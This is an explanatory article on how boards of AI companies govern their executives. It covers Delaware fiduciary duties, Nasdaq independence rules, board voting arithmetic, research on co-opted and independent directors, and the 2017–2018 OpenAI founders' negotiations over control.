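# Executives, founders and independent directors on the boards of AI companies

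## What directors do and who counts as independent

A board of directors holds final legal authority over a company. Directors appoint the chief executive, set the chief executive's pay, and can dismiss the chief executive if they lose confidence. They also approve the company's largest decisions. At the leading artificial intelligence companies, the chief executive and other founders often sit on the board or control who else does, so they have some influence over their own supervision. Some of these companies have added unusual arrangements, such as the trust that appoints most of the directors at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. These arrangements still rest on ordinary company law, mostly that of Delaware, the US state where most large American companies are incorporated.

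### The board and the managers

Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board either manages a company's business or directs the people who do. In all but small companies, it directs them. Anthropic describes the usual division of labour in an account of its own governance, where the board selects and oversees the leadership team, especially the chief executive, and those leaders hire and manage everyone else. So at an AI company, the managers decide which models to train and what to charge for them, while the board decides who runs the company, whether to sell it and on what terms to raise money.

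The division of work between directors and executives can change. A board may take up any question it likes, including whether to release a particular model, and it may delegate much of its own work to committees of directors. *Board Governance in Times of Change and Disruption* (Association of Corporate Counsel, 2025) says that the bylaws (a company's internal rules) may let a chief executive hire other senior executives, but that the directors on the pay committee should still review the terms rather than simply approve them.

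Shareholders elect directors, normally with one vote per share. Holders of a majority of the votes can also remove a director, with or without cause. But on a staggered board, where only some of the directors come up for election each year, shareholders usually need a cause such as misconduct. A company's charter, its founding document, can also give one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. The right to elect or remove particular directors is called appointing power. Voting control is broader and means holding enough votes to decide most questions put to shareholders, however much of the company one owns. For example, if a founder owns 15 of every 100 shares, and each of those carries ten votes while the other 85 carry one, the founder casts 150 of 235 votes, or 64%.

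In a Delaware company with shareholders, the board can dismiss a chief executive who is also a director, but it cannot remove that person from the board. *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, cites *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010), in which the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, struck down a proposed bylaw to shrink a board because it conflicted with this rule. A dismissed chief executive may therefore still vote at board meetings, unless the charter or a contract ties the seat to the job.

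### Why "non-employee" and "independent" differ

An executive director is a board member who is also a manager or employee of the company. A non-employee director does not work there, whether or not they have other ties to it. An independent director is a non-employee director with no tie to the company or its managers that would bias their judgement, and what counts as such a tie depends on the rule in question. (A board observer is none of these: observers attend meetings under a contract and have no vote.)

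An AI company's board might include a partner at a venture capital fund that invested early, the chief executive of a firm that sells the company chips, and an old friend of the founder. If none of them draws a salary from the company, all three are non-employee directors, but it is harder to say whether they are independent.

Nasdaq, one of the two main US stock exchanges, leaves the decision to each listed company's own board, within limits that its Listing Rule 5605 lays down. A director is not independent if they are an executive or other employee, or if they have any relationship that in the board's opinion would interfere with independent judgement. Whatever the board's opinion, the rule also excludes anyone who:

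- worked for the company in the past three years, or has a close relative who was one of its executive officers in that time;
- received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months of the past three years, apart from fees for board service, or has a close relative who did so other than as an ordinary employee;
- is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer of an organisation that did business with the company, or has a close relative who is, where the payments in the current year or any of the past three came to more than 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is greater;
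- is an executive officer of another company whose pay committee included one of this company's executives in the past three years, or has a close relative who is;
- is a partner in the company's outside auditor or worked on its audit in the past three years, or has a close relative to whom this applies.

The chip seller's chief executive can count as independent only if the AI company's payments are no more than 5% of the seller's revenue. If the seller has revenue of $10 billion, its chief executive can still qualify when the AI company buys $400 million of chips in a year, but not when it buys $600 million. The venture partner often qualifies too, because Nasdaq does not treat owning shares as a bar in itself, and payments that arise solely from investing in the company's shares do not count towards the 5%. No fixed limit covers friendship, so the friend could be excluded only under the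 general clause, which the friend's fellow directors apply.

Delaware judges approach the matter from the other end. They take one decision and ask whether this director could judge it impartially. Micheletti, Welch and Lynch (2017), in *Delaware Supreme Court Rules on Director Independence*, describe a case that happens to contain both an investor's partner and a friend. A shareholder of the games company Zynga wanted to sue its founder, Mark Pincus, who held 61% of the votes, and another director, Reid Hoffman, over share sales shortly before the price fell. The claim belonged to the company, so the shareholder first had to give reasons to doubt that a majority of the nine directors could decide fairly whether to bring it. Pincus and Hoffman made two. The Delaware Supreme Court, by four to one, added three more:

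- Ellen Siminoff, who with her husband owned a private aeroplane jointly with Pincus, which the majority took as a sign of very close friendship;
- William Gordon and John Doerr, partners at the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, which owned 9.2% of Zynga and had also invested in a company that Pincus's wife co-founded.

The majority gave weight to the fact that Zynga's own board had not classed Gordon and Doerr as independent under the Nasdaq rules. The dissenting judge thought the aeroplane showed only a business relationship, and that ordinary dealings between investors and entrepreneurs proved little without facts about how much money was at stake. The facts were indeed thin, because the court was deciding only whether the suit could go ahead. But the majority's reasoning applies well beyond Zynga, since venture firms compete to finance talented founders, and a partner who hopes to join a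 founder's next deal has a reason not to sue that founder.

A 2025 amendment to the Delaware Code has since moved the state's courts closer to the stock exchange test. Courts now presume that a listed company's director who meets the exchange's criteria is disinterested in a transaction to which the director is not a party. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome the presumption, and the director's nomination by someone with a stake in the deal is not enough by itself. The state's supreme court upheld the law in February 2026, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026). A board's own description of a director as independent now carries more legal weight than it did in the Zynga case, although it may reveal little about the director's actual independence.

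Nasdaq requires a majority of a listed company's directors to be independent, and those directors must meet regularly without management. Newly listed companies have a year to comply. A controlled company, in which one person, group or other company holds more than half of the votes for directors, is exempt from the majority rule and from the rules that put independent directors in charge of executive pay and nominations. It must still have an independent audit committee and hold the separate meetings. The exemption therefore covers the companies where outside directors already have the least power. A founder's 40% of the votes is not enough for the exemption, although Delaware law may still treat that founder as a controlling shareholder. The Delaware threshold can be as low as a third of the votes if the holder also runs the company and has power equivalent to a majority. None of these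 listing rules apply to private companies, so their boards can set their own definition of independence.

### Whose interests directors serve

Directors owe fiduciary duties, the obligations of someone who looks after other people's property. An article on OpenAI in LegalTech News sets out the two main ones. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves properly before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. In an ordinary company, directors may consider employees or the public only so far as doing so also serves the shareholders' financial interests. If they sell control of the company, they must try to get the best price reasonably available.

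A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors have a wider duty. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, they must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. It was uncertain how much this duty changed what directors must do in a sale until July 2026, when the Court of Chancery ruled in a case about MPower Financing, which lends to international students. MPower was short of cash, and two of its lenders offered $20 million, later raised to about $28 million, with an option to convert existing debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last financing round, in 2021. Full conversion would have raised the lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%. According to Cooley's *Court Holds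 Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), the judge held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to seek the best price in such a deal, because they cannot maximise one interest while balancing three. The law firm Wachtell Lipton stresses that these directors "can and must" balance these interests.

The duty is weaker than the word "must" suggests, because the statute deems a director to have met it if the decision was informed, disinterested and one that some person of sound judgement would approve. Members of the public cannot sue, because the directors owe them no duty. Only shareholders can, and together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth if that is less. In the MPower case, the shareholders challenged only the search for a better financial offer and did not allege that the directors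 had neglected the other two interests. Cooley points out that the board won for that reason, not because its records showed any balancing. Anthropic, itself a public benefit corporation, concedes that this legal form lets directors weigh the public interest without making them accountable to the public.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe the same duties of care and loyalty as a company's directors, but they owe them to an organisation with a charitable mission. Delaware courts measure these duties by standards from for-profit cases. The directors often choose their own successors, so no outside owner can vote them out. Lawyers writing in LegalTech News doubted that directors of a nonprofit that controls a business could put the interests of "all of humanity" entirely ahead of the business's investors and employees. No court had settled the point when they wrote.

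### What it takes to oversee a chief executive

Directors' duties define their goals. To act on those duties against a chief executive's wishes, directors need votes, information, time and a way to enforce their decision.

If n directors are present with one vote each, a majority is m = ⌊n/2⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. If o of them are outsiders (here, non-employee directors) and all agree, they need max(0, m − o) insiders to vote with them. On a board of six with three outsiders, like OpenAI's in 2023, m is 4, so the outsiders need one insider. A tie defeats the motion, so a chief executive keeps the job if the board splits evenly on dismissal.

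A hypothetical board has seven members. Three are founders who work at the company, one of them as chief executive. The other four are a partner at one of the company's investors and three independent directors.

| Situation | Votes present (n) | Majority (m) | Outsiders' votes (o) | Insiders needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Investor's partner leaves the room over a conflict | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
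| One independent director has resigned | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Same vacancy, chief executive leaves the room | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Same vacancy, chief executive stays but abstains | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Same vacancy, an outsider chairs with a casting vote | 6 | 3 plus the casting vote | 3 | 0 |
| Full board, charter gives the chief executive two votes | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The four outsiders control the full board only if the investor's partner votes with the three independent directors, and one resignation ends that control. Real boards have fought over majorities this narrow. A Delaware court opinion describes a meeting where a director named Bäcker announced that he had a 2–1 majority and told two other participants to leave the call because they were not board members. With one ally, and over the third director's dissent, he then fired the chief executive, took the job himself and filled the seat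 he had just vacated. The courts later undid these acts because they found that Bäcker had used deception to hold the meeting.

Recusal, where a director with a conflict of interest stands aside, can help or hurt depending on who does it and how. Delaware requires a majority of the directors present, so staying in the room and abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Company rules can instead require a fixed number of votes, in which case leaving the room makes no difference. In an example from the law firm Boardman Clark's *My Director or Shareholder decided to “abstain” from a vote*, a measure that needs four votes fails with three in favour, two against and two abstaining. Delaware law doesn't automatically exclude conflicted directors from the meeting, and they may count towards the quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting. Britain's default rules are stricter. Under *The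 Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008* (2008), a director with an interest in a deal with the company normally doesn't count towards the quorum or the vote.

The *Model Articles for Private Companies Limited by Shares*, which set British default rules, also give the chair a casting vote to break ties, unless a conflict of interest bars the chair from taking part. If a founder were chair, the casting vote in the table would go to the insiders, and three of them could pass their own proposals against three outsiders. Delaware has no such default, but a charter there can give a named director extra votes.

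A board also needs a quorum to vote. In Delaware the default is a majority of all seats, usually read to include vacant ones, so the invented board needs four directors present. After the resignation, the three remaining outsiders cannot hold a valid meeting if every founder stays away. If one founder attends and votes no, the outsiders win 3–1. Directors can act without a meeting only if all of them consent in writing, which a chief executive facing dismissal is unlikely to do.

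Directors' access to information is harder to measure. The law sensibly protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, since part-time directors cannot check everything themselves. But this means that the chief executive's staff usually prepare the evidence the board uses to judge the chief executive. Meetings without management let directors compare what each has heard, and a committee with its own lawyers and financial advisers can find out more. MPower's three independent directors had both kinds of adviser and opened the company's records to rival financiers.

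MPower's directors had little time because a fundraising effort begun in late 2024 had failed and the company's loan terms required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025. Independent directors generally have other jobs. They can join meetings by telephone or video, but they cannot send a substitute to vote for them. A chief executive works on the company's affairs all week and often decides when a question reaches the board. Directors can also surprise an executive. The Association of Corporate Counsel notes that Delaware directors may not have to warn an executive on the board that dismissal is on the agenda of a regular meeting.

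A board's decision may be reversed even if the vote was valid. In *Klaassen v. Allegro* (Laster 2013), a software company's board had replaced its chief executive, Eldon Klaassen, although he held a majority of the shareholder votes. Klaassen signed a written consent to remove two of the directors and fill three seats, and sued to get his job back. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2014 because he had gone along with it for too long before suing, but a controlling shareholder who acts faster can replace the board and have the new directors reverse the decision. Staff and investors don't have this legal power, but they can threaten to leave or withhold money. LegalTech News concluded from OpenAI's experience in 2023 that this kind of power can outweigh a board's legal authority.

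## What research on other companies says about insiders and outsiders on boards

Directors may have the legal power to dismiss a chief executive but never use it. Economists have studied when directors do use this power, mainly with data on large listed American companies and start-ups funded by venture capital. They usually judge a board by profits, share prices or valuations, a narrower test than an AI company with a public mission sets itself. But their work helps to explain how a board full of outsiders can fail to supervise a company's executives.

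### How success brings a friendlier board

Chief executives commonly influence who joins the board that supervises them. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, asked how such a board could still be effective. They modelled the bargaining between a chief executive and the existing directors, roughly as follows:

1. The directors cannot observe the chief executive's ability directly, so they estimate it from past results.
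2. They compare this estimate with what they expect from a successor. If the successor looks better, they replace the chief executive.
3. If the chief executive looks better, the directors would lose by a departure, which gives the chief executive bargaining power.
4. The chief executive uses that power to influence who fills vacancies. Less independent directors monitor less, so the job becomes safer.

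Suppose the directors expect the present chief executive to earn the company $150 million a year, and a typical successor to earn it $100 million. The chief executive can then win concessions worth up to $50 million a year, such as a friendly new director, before the directors would do better with someone else. If two bad years cut their estimate for the chief executive to $90 million, that bargaining power disappears.

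Each concession is reasonable when the directors make it, but directors who join in good years are often still there when results turn bad. The model also implies that success can lead to a friendly board, so a researcher who finds that companies with friendly boards do well learns little about whether friendliness helps.

### Why a strict board may learn less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) starts from the fact that directors both advise and monitor the chief executive. They need the chief executive's information for both jobs. A chief executive who shares it gets better advice, but also makes it easier for the board to interfere. The stricter the board, the greater that risk, and beyond some point the chief executive stops sharing.

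This example uses the equations in Adams and Ferreira's 2005 working paper. A company must decide how long to delay a product launch. The best delay for shareholders is between 0 and 12 months, with every length equally likely beforehand. The chief executive always wants to launch one month earlier than is best for shareholders. Shareholders lose the square of the error in months, so they lose 4 if the delay is off by two months and 9 if it is off by three.

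Only the chief executive knows which facts matter to the decision. If the chief executive withholds them, the best anyone can do is guess six months, with an average loss of 12. The chief executive then subtracts the usual month and picks five, which raises the average loss to 13.

If the chief executive shares the facts, the directors can work out the best delay. But they know that the chief executive will cut a month from whatever delay they recommend, so they have a reason to exaggerate. The chief executive knows this, and so can believe nothing more precise than whether the best delay is shorter or longer than four months. That advice reduces the loss from uncertainty from 12 to 4. The chief executive's bias adds 1, so shareholders lose 5 on average.

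The board may also overrule the chief executive. Its independence, I, ranges from 0 to 1. The probability that it makes the decision itself is I times the loss it would prevent, divided by 144 (the square of the twelve-month range). An informed board would prevent the whole loss of 5, while an uninformed one would choose six months instead of five and prevent only 1.

Now suppose the chief executive values staying in charge at 576 on the same scale, a very high figure. Sharing the facts brings advice worth 8, the fall from 12 to 4, but it also raises the chance of a board takeover by 4I/144. In a takeover the chief executive loses 572, which is 576 minus the remaining uncertainty of 4 that an informed board would remove. The expected loss from sharing is therefore about 15.9 × I, so the chief executive shares the facts only if I is no more than about 0.5.

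| | Friendlier board (I = 0.5) | Strict board (I = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's gain from better advice | 8 | 8 |
| Chief executive's cost from more interference | 7.9 | 15.9 |
| Does the chief executive share the facts? | Yes | No |
| Chance that the board overrules the chief executive | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Shareholders' average loss | 4.9 | 13.0 |

Although the friendlier board is less willing to overrule the chief executive, it does so more than twice as often because it knows the facts. A strict board that obtained the facts another way would do slightly better still, with a 3.5% chance of overruling and an average loss of 4.8. The result also depends on how much the chief executive cares about control. A chief executive who valued staying in charge at less than about 292 would share the facts even with the strictest board.

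So the model is an argument against adding independent directors without making them better informed. Adams and Ferreira also consider splitting the board in two, as in Germany, where a supervisory board monitors and a management board runs the company. The supervisory board can then be fully independent without worsening the advice the chief executive gets. But a chief executive who dislikes interference tells the supervisory board nothing, so in the model shareholders prefer two boards only when the chief executive values control highly. These results are theoretical, and Adams and Ferreira acknowledge that it would be hard to test how much chief executives tell their boards.

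### Whether independent directors dismiss weak chief executives

Boards rarely dismiss chief executives. According to Jenter and Lewellen (2020), earlier studies found that the yearly chance of a chief executive being forced out was only 2 to 6 percentage points higher at companies in the worst-performing tenth than at companies in the best-performing tenth.

Outsiders seem to make some difference to whether a board replaces its chief executive. In *Outside directors and CEO turnover*, Weisbach (1988) found that chief executives' resignations were more closely tied to poor results where outsiders dominated the board than where insiders did. Hermalin and Weisbach (2001) surveyed the research in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* and found that a board's composition was not related to the company's overall performance, but was related to particular decisions, including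 whether to replace the chief executive.

Outside directors also need time for the job. *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2004) examined American industrial companies with busy boards, where most of the outside directors sat on three or more boards. The link between poor performance and the chief executive's dismissal was no stronger at companies with independent but busy boards than at companies where insiders dominated the board.

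Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, suspected that the usual definition of independence matters less than who was in charge when a director joined. They call a director who joined after the chief executive took office "co-opted", reasoning that the chief executive probably influenced the appointment. Across the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small listed American companies, 69% of directors between 1996 and 2010 were independent in the conventional sense, but 47% were co-opted. Only about a third were both independent and already on the board when the chief executive started.

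They then measured how strongly a poor share price raised the chance that a chief executive would be forced out. A one-standard-deviation increase in co-option, roughly from five to eight co-opted directors on a board of ten, weakened this link by almost two-thirds. On a fully co-opted board, the link had about 7% of its average strength. The share of directors who were independent in the conventional sense made no significant difference. Chief executives with more co-opted boards also received higher pay, but their pay was not more closely tied to performance.

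There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Companies seldom admit to dismissing a chief executive, so Coles and colleagues counted every departure before the age of 60 as forced, and some of those people must have left for a better job. They also found that co-option was associated with more forced departures when share performance was average, which is odd if co-opted directors are simply loyal. This is possibly because co-option builds up during a chief executive's time in office, so it tends to be high when they leave. The main result still held after they adjusted for length of service.

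Later work supports the main finding, but researchers disagree about whether the effect is harmful. The review *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* cites a 2019 study in which co-opted directors again made a chief executive's dismissal less likely. It also describes researchers who see a benefit in this protection, because a chief executive who doesn't fear being dismissed over one bad year can pursue innovations that take longer to produce results.

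### What happened when rules required more outsiders

If successful chief executives obtain friendlier boards, a fair test of board independence requires boards that changed for some other reason. New rules in the United States forced some boards to change. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to have only independent directors on their audit committees, and the stock exchanges soon required independent majorities on the full board. Some companies already complied, while others had to find new directors.

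Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, compared the two groups. They expected outsiders to help companies that were easy to learn about and to harm those that were not. They measured how hard it was to get information about a company by the number of stock analysts who followed it, how far the analysts' profit forecasts missed and how much the forecasts differed. A 2007 draft by Duchin and colleagues gives figures for 2,897 companies, of which 36% did not comply with the act's audit rule in 2000. On average, adding outsiders made no clear difference. But where information was easy to get, raising their share of the board by ten percentage points increased the yearly return on assets by 2.9 percentage points, and where information was hard to get, it reduced the return by 3.9 points.

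If that result held up, it would strongly support the idea behind the friendly-board model. But some of the draft's other estimates are hard to believe. The same ten-point change, or one seat on a board of ten, is associated with five-year share returns that are 88 percentage points higher at companies outsiders could understand easily and 69 points lower at companies they could not.

Atanasov and Black (2021), in *The Trouble with Instruments*, re-examined the study and found a more basic problem. The companies that had to change their boards already differed from those that did not, and the two groups were on different paths. Once Atanasov and Black compared only similar companies, non-compliance no longer predicted which boards would add outsiders, so the method could not measure the effect of adding them. According to the paper's reference list, Duchin and colleagues posted comments on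 an earlier version of this critique in 2015.

Atanasov and Black also found similar faults in other papers that relied on the same rules. Guo and Masulis, for instance, reported that companies that had to add independent directors, or make their nominating committee fully independent, became more likely to dismiss chief executives after poor results. The effect was stronger where the chief executive had sat on the nominating committee. This finding fits the evidence on co-option well, but it comes from the same rule changes. Coles and colleagues also used these rule changes, though only to check their main results.

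South Korea made a sharper change in 1999, when it began requiring large companies to fill at least half of their board seats with outside directors. Almost none had done so before. The reform also required audit and nominating committees. According to Black, Kim and Nasev (2020), earlier research found that it had strong effects on companies' market value. Going from no outsiders to half the board may matter much more than adding another outsider to an American board that already has six.

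Companies can also comply without changing much. Wintoki and Xi (2019) found that some American companies met the new rules by appointing outsiders who had ties to their executives. Others reclassified directors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) treats this as partly cosmetic, but concludes that many of the old boards had suited their companies. Coles and colleagues point out that the rules could even increase co-option, because every new independent director joined under the sitting chief executive.

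### Founders and investors on start-up boards

Young AI companies resemble start-ups more than S&P 1500 companies. In *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, Ewens and Malenko (2025) used official filings and a commercial database to reconstruct the boards of 7,780 venture-backed start-ups from 2002 to 2017, and classified the directors by hand. The average board had 4.5 members: about two investors, 1.7 executives and 0.8 independent directors. Independent directors were those with no affiliation to the founders or investors, a stricter test for investors than Nasdaq's rule.

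Control typically passed from founders to investors in stages. After the first financing round, executives held a majority of board seats at 47% of companies. After the second, neither executives nor investors had a majority at 36% of companies, and the median company had two executives, two investors and one independent director. By the fourth round, investors held a majority at 62% of companies. The founders' shrinking share of the company explained only part of this shift.

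In the middle stage, the independent director decides any dispute between founders and investors, a job Ewens and Malenko describe as mediation. Each side fears that the other will use a majority for its own benefit, for example to force a sale or to keep a failing founder in place. Giving a neutral person the deciding vote lets investors risk their money and founders risk their careers. Unlike giving advice, this job requires a seat with a vote.

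Some of the evidence supports this explanation directly. When the first round included an investor with a record of replacing chief executives, an independent director was 19% more likely to hold the deciding vote. An independent director was less likely to hold it when the investor had backed the same founder or chief executive before. These findings cover only who sits on boards, so they do not show how the independent directors voted or whether they voted well.

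Bargaining power also affects who controls the board. Investors controlled the board after the second funding round at 60% of companies that first raised venture money in 2003, but at only about 25% of those that first did so in 2013. Private capital became more plentiful over that decade. Ewens and Malenko also studied the arrival of Amazon's rented computing in 2006, which let some kinds of start-up manage without buying their own servers. Investor control became less common in those industries than in others, as one would expect if founders give up seats in exchange for money they need.

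Start-ups may be worth less when their founders keep control. In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, Wasserman (2017) describes a "control dilemma" in which founders need outside resources to build a valuable company but must give up control to get them. Wasserman found that, among 6,130 American start-ups, those whose founder still controlled the board or was still chief executive were significantly less valuable. SmartCompany reported the difference as more than 20%. Earlier, in *The founder's dilemma*, Wasserman (2008) described the choice as one between being "rich" and being "king", and found that the higher returns often came after a professional manager replaced the founder.

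Removing a particular founder would not necessarily raise a company's value. A start-up with poor prospects may fail to attract investors or an experienced manager, which leaves its founder in control by default. Losing a charismatic or creative founder can also unsettle investors, according to *For Startups Giving Up Control Is Key to Creating Value*, strategy+business' summary of this research.

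### The case for and against executives on the board

The best argument for having executives other than the chief executive on a board is their knowledge of the company. A second executive in the boardroom can confirm or contradict what the chief executive reports, as Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, did for its outside directors in 2023. Directors can also judge a possible successor better after years of meetings than after a few interviews. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, this would weaken the chief executive's bargaining power, which depends on how the chief executive compares with possible replacements.

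The best argument against having these executives on the board is that they work for the person they are supposed to judge. In Adams and Ferreira's model, boards with more insiders find it harder to monitor the chief executive because insiders' careers depend on him or her. Executives also take seats that outsiders could fill. If the earlier hypothetical board of seven had one executive instead of three, the outsiders could dismiss the chief executive even if two of them voted against it.

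An executive can brief the board without having a vote, so outside directors can get the executive's knowledge without giving up a seat. But the executive may not speak frankly. A board seat gives a dissenting executive a little protection, because a chief executive without enough shareholder votes can usually fire them but not remove them from the board. Co-founders may need this protection less, since they often have large shareholdings and reputations of their own. They are probably the insiders most able to contradict a chief executive and the ones whose disagreements can do the most damage.

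### Which findings carry over to AI companies

Of this research, the bargaining model probably applies best to AI companies. Few people have run a leading AI company, so directors considering a dismissal may see no successor they trust. If staff and investors are loyal to the founder, the directors risk losing them too, which gives the founder more bargaining power.

Outside directors probably have more trouble getting reliable information at AI companies than at ordinary companies. Stock analysts rarely publish profit forecasts for private companies, so outsiders have less to check management's account against. The directors' hardest questions, such as whether a new model is safe to release, depend on tests that employees design and run. The statistical evidence that outsiders do harm in such conditions is weak because of what Atanasov and Black found, but the reasoning behind the friendly-board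 model does not depend on that evidence.

A public mission could make the problem even harder, because directors who must weigh public safety against profit may disagree with their chief executive more than ordinary directors do. In the worked example, the chief executive and the board disagreed by one month, and the board's advice left an uncertainty of 4. If they disagreed by two months, the advice would leave an uncertainty of 7, and at three months the chief executive would learn nothing from it. Greater disagreement would also give the directors more reason to monitor, and the chief executive would get less useful advice in exchange for being open.

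The measure of co-option works poorly for AI companies whose founder is still chief executive. Every director except the original ones joined after the founder took charge, so nearly the whole board counts as co-opted, whether a director is the founder's friend or was chosen by outside trustees. For these companies, it makes more sense to ask who has the power to appoint directors, which is closer to what Guo and Masulis studied in their work on nominating committees.

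The start-up findings have conflicting implications for AI companies. Companies that train large models need enormous amounts of money, and the evidence from Amazon's rented computing suggests that founders who need more capital give up more board seats. But founders keep more seats when investors compete to finance them, and investors have competed fiercely for the best-known AI researchers. Ewens and Malenko's data end in 2017, too early to show which effect is stronger at AI companies.

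The largest gap in these studies is that they define failure financially. Coles and colleagues asked whether boards dismissed chief executives after the share price fell. An AI company could neglect safety for years while its value rose, and a board that acted only on poor financial results would have no reason to step in.

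## OpenAI, 2017–2018: the founders' dispute over control

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its founders included Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX and supplied most of the early money; Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator; the engineer Greg Brockman; and Ilya Sutskever, who led the research. In 2017 these four tried to set up a for-profit company but could not agree on who would control it. Musk left the board in 2018. He launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024.

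The lawsuit produced an unusually full public record of founders bargaining over board seats, though each side has quoted the passages that help its own case. OpenAI (2024) printed many of the emails in full, but did so to argue against Musk.

### What Musk asked for

Musk had doubted the nonprofit form from the start. In November 2015 he told Altman that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better. By July 2017 Sutskever wanted to increase OpenAI's specialised chips from 600 to 5,000, and thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI about as capable as a person at most tasks) might require up to $10 billion of hardware. Donations were unlikely to cover that. After a meeting that month, Brockman noted that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that a nonprofit might no longer be right. In August OpenAI's software beat the best human players at a one-on-one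 version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk told the others to take the next step.

They then negotiated for about six weeks. Musk's go-between, Shivon Zilis, told Brockman on 4 September that Musk seemed fairly fixed on 50–60% of the shares. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had first suggested 90%, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial. Musk also wanted to be chief executive. According to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026), Brockman recalled that Musk began one meeting seemingly open to Altman having the job but ended it by saying people needed to know that Musk was in charge. Altman wanted the title too, and his co-founders complained that his reasons kept changing.

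The board seats took longer to settle. In early September Brockman and Zilis understood the proposal to guarantee Musk three seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was larger. In an email on the night of 12 September, Musk asked for four seats, which the investors in the first funding round, mostly Musk himself, would appoint. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold the other three, elected by the ordinary shareholders. The fourth seat would have given Musk a majority on the seven-member board, so he would not have needed an ally to win a vote.

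Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He did not expect to fill his four seats immediately, and he wanted the board to grow to 12 or perhaps 16 as it added independent directors and one director for each new lead investor. At 16, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, which he called the least he would be comfortable with. He set no date for any of this. He did propose that adding or removing a director should need the agreement of all but one of the existing directors. If everyone voted, the arithmetic would have been:

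| Directors on the board | Votes for a majority | What Musk's four directors could do alone | Votes needed to add another director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | Pass any ordinary decision | 6 |
| 8 | 5 | Block any decision | 7 |
| 9 | 5 | Neither | 8 |
| 16 | 9 | Neither | 15 |

An eighth director would have ended Musk's majority, but any two directors could have blocked the appointment. Musk would have appointed four directors, so his control would have been temporary only if his own appointees agreed to end it. The other three founders could also have blocked new directors, so he could not have packed the board with allies.

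Musk's shares might eventually have mattered more. Brockman and Zilis discussed whether the company would later move to a traditional board, but they did not know. If shareholders had later elected all the directors by ordinary vote, an owner of 50–60% could have chosen every one. Musk thought such worries were remote because, in his experience, a single vote almost never decides anything on a board of sensible people.

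On 15 September Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation named Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. as the new company.

### The objections that ended the talks

Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting these terms, but on 20 September they sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They objected mainly that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want such control. They answered that he had shown during the negotiation how much control mattered to him, for example by insisting on being chief executive, a job he said he would hate. They feared he would change his mind about giving up control once the company was succeeding.

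Musk had argued that Brockman and Sutskever's greatest power was their freedom to leave. They disagreed because they thought a company close to AGI would matter more than any individual in it. Staff members' ability to restrain a chief executive by threatening to quit depends on how hard they are to replace, and Brockman and Sutskever expected to become easier to replace.

They wrote that Altman had been a real counterbalance to Musk at the nonprofit, but that they could not fully trust his judgement because they did not understand what he wanted. They also admitted that they had not pressed Musk on control because they had been thinking about their own shares. This is a fairly direct example of why executives can make poor monitors. Brockman also had financial ties to both candidates for chief executive. In August Birchall had told Musk that Altman had given Brockman a $10 million deal,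 which would naturally increase Brockman's allegiance to Altman. Musk offered free Teslas, and Brockman took one, although he testified that he believed the offer was an attempt to influence him.

Musk replied within ten minutes, "Discussions are over," and said he would give no more money until the others committed to staying. Altman answered the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, according to a court exhibit reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Musk had already stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million in May, according to questioning at the trial. OpenAI has said that Reid Hoffman, the investor and former Zynga director, covered salaries and running costs.

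### Two accounts of the same autumn

The defendants say the talks failed because Musk demanded full control and the others refused. Altman testified that nobody should control AGI alone, however good their intentions. He recalled a "hair-raising" moment when his co-founders asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, and Musk said perhaps it should pass to his children.

Musk testified that he had always given his money and name to a charity. According to Quartz, he acknowledged knowing about the for-profit talks but said Altman had assured him OpenAI would not convert. He complained that the other founders had let the company take most of the nonprofit's value, though he did not object to a company that served the nonprofit.

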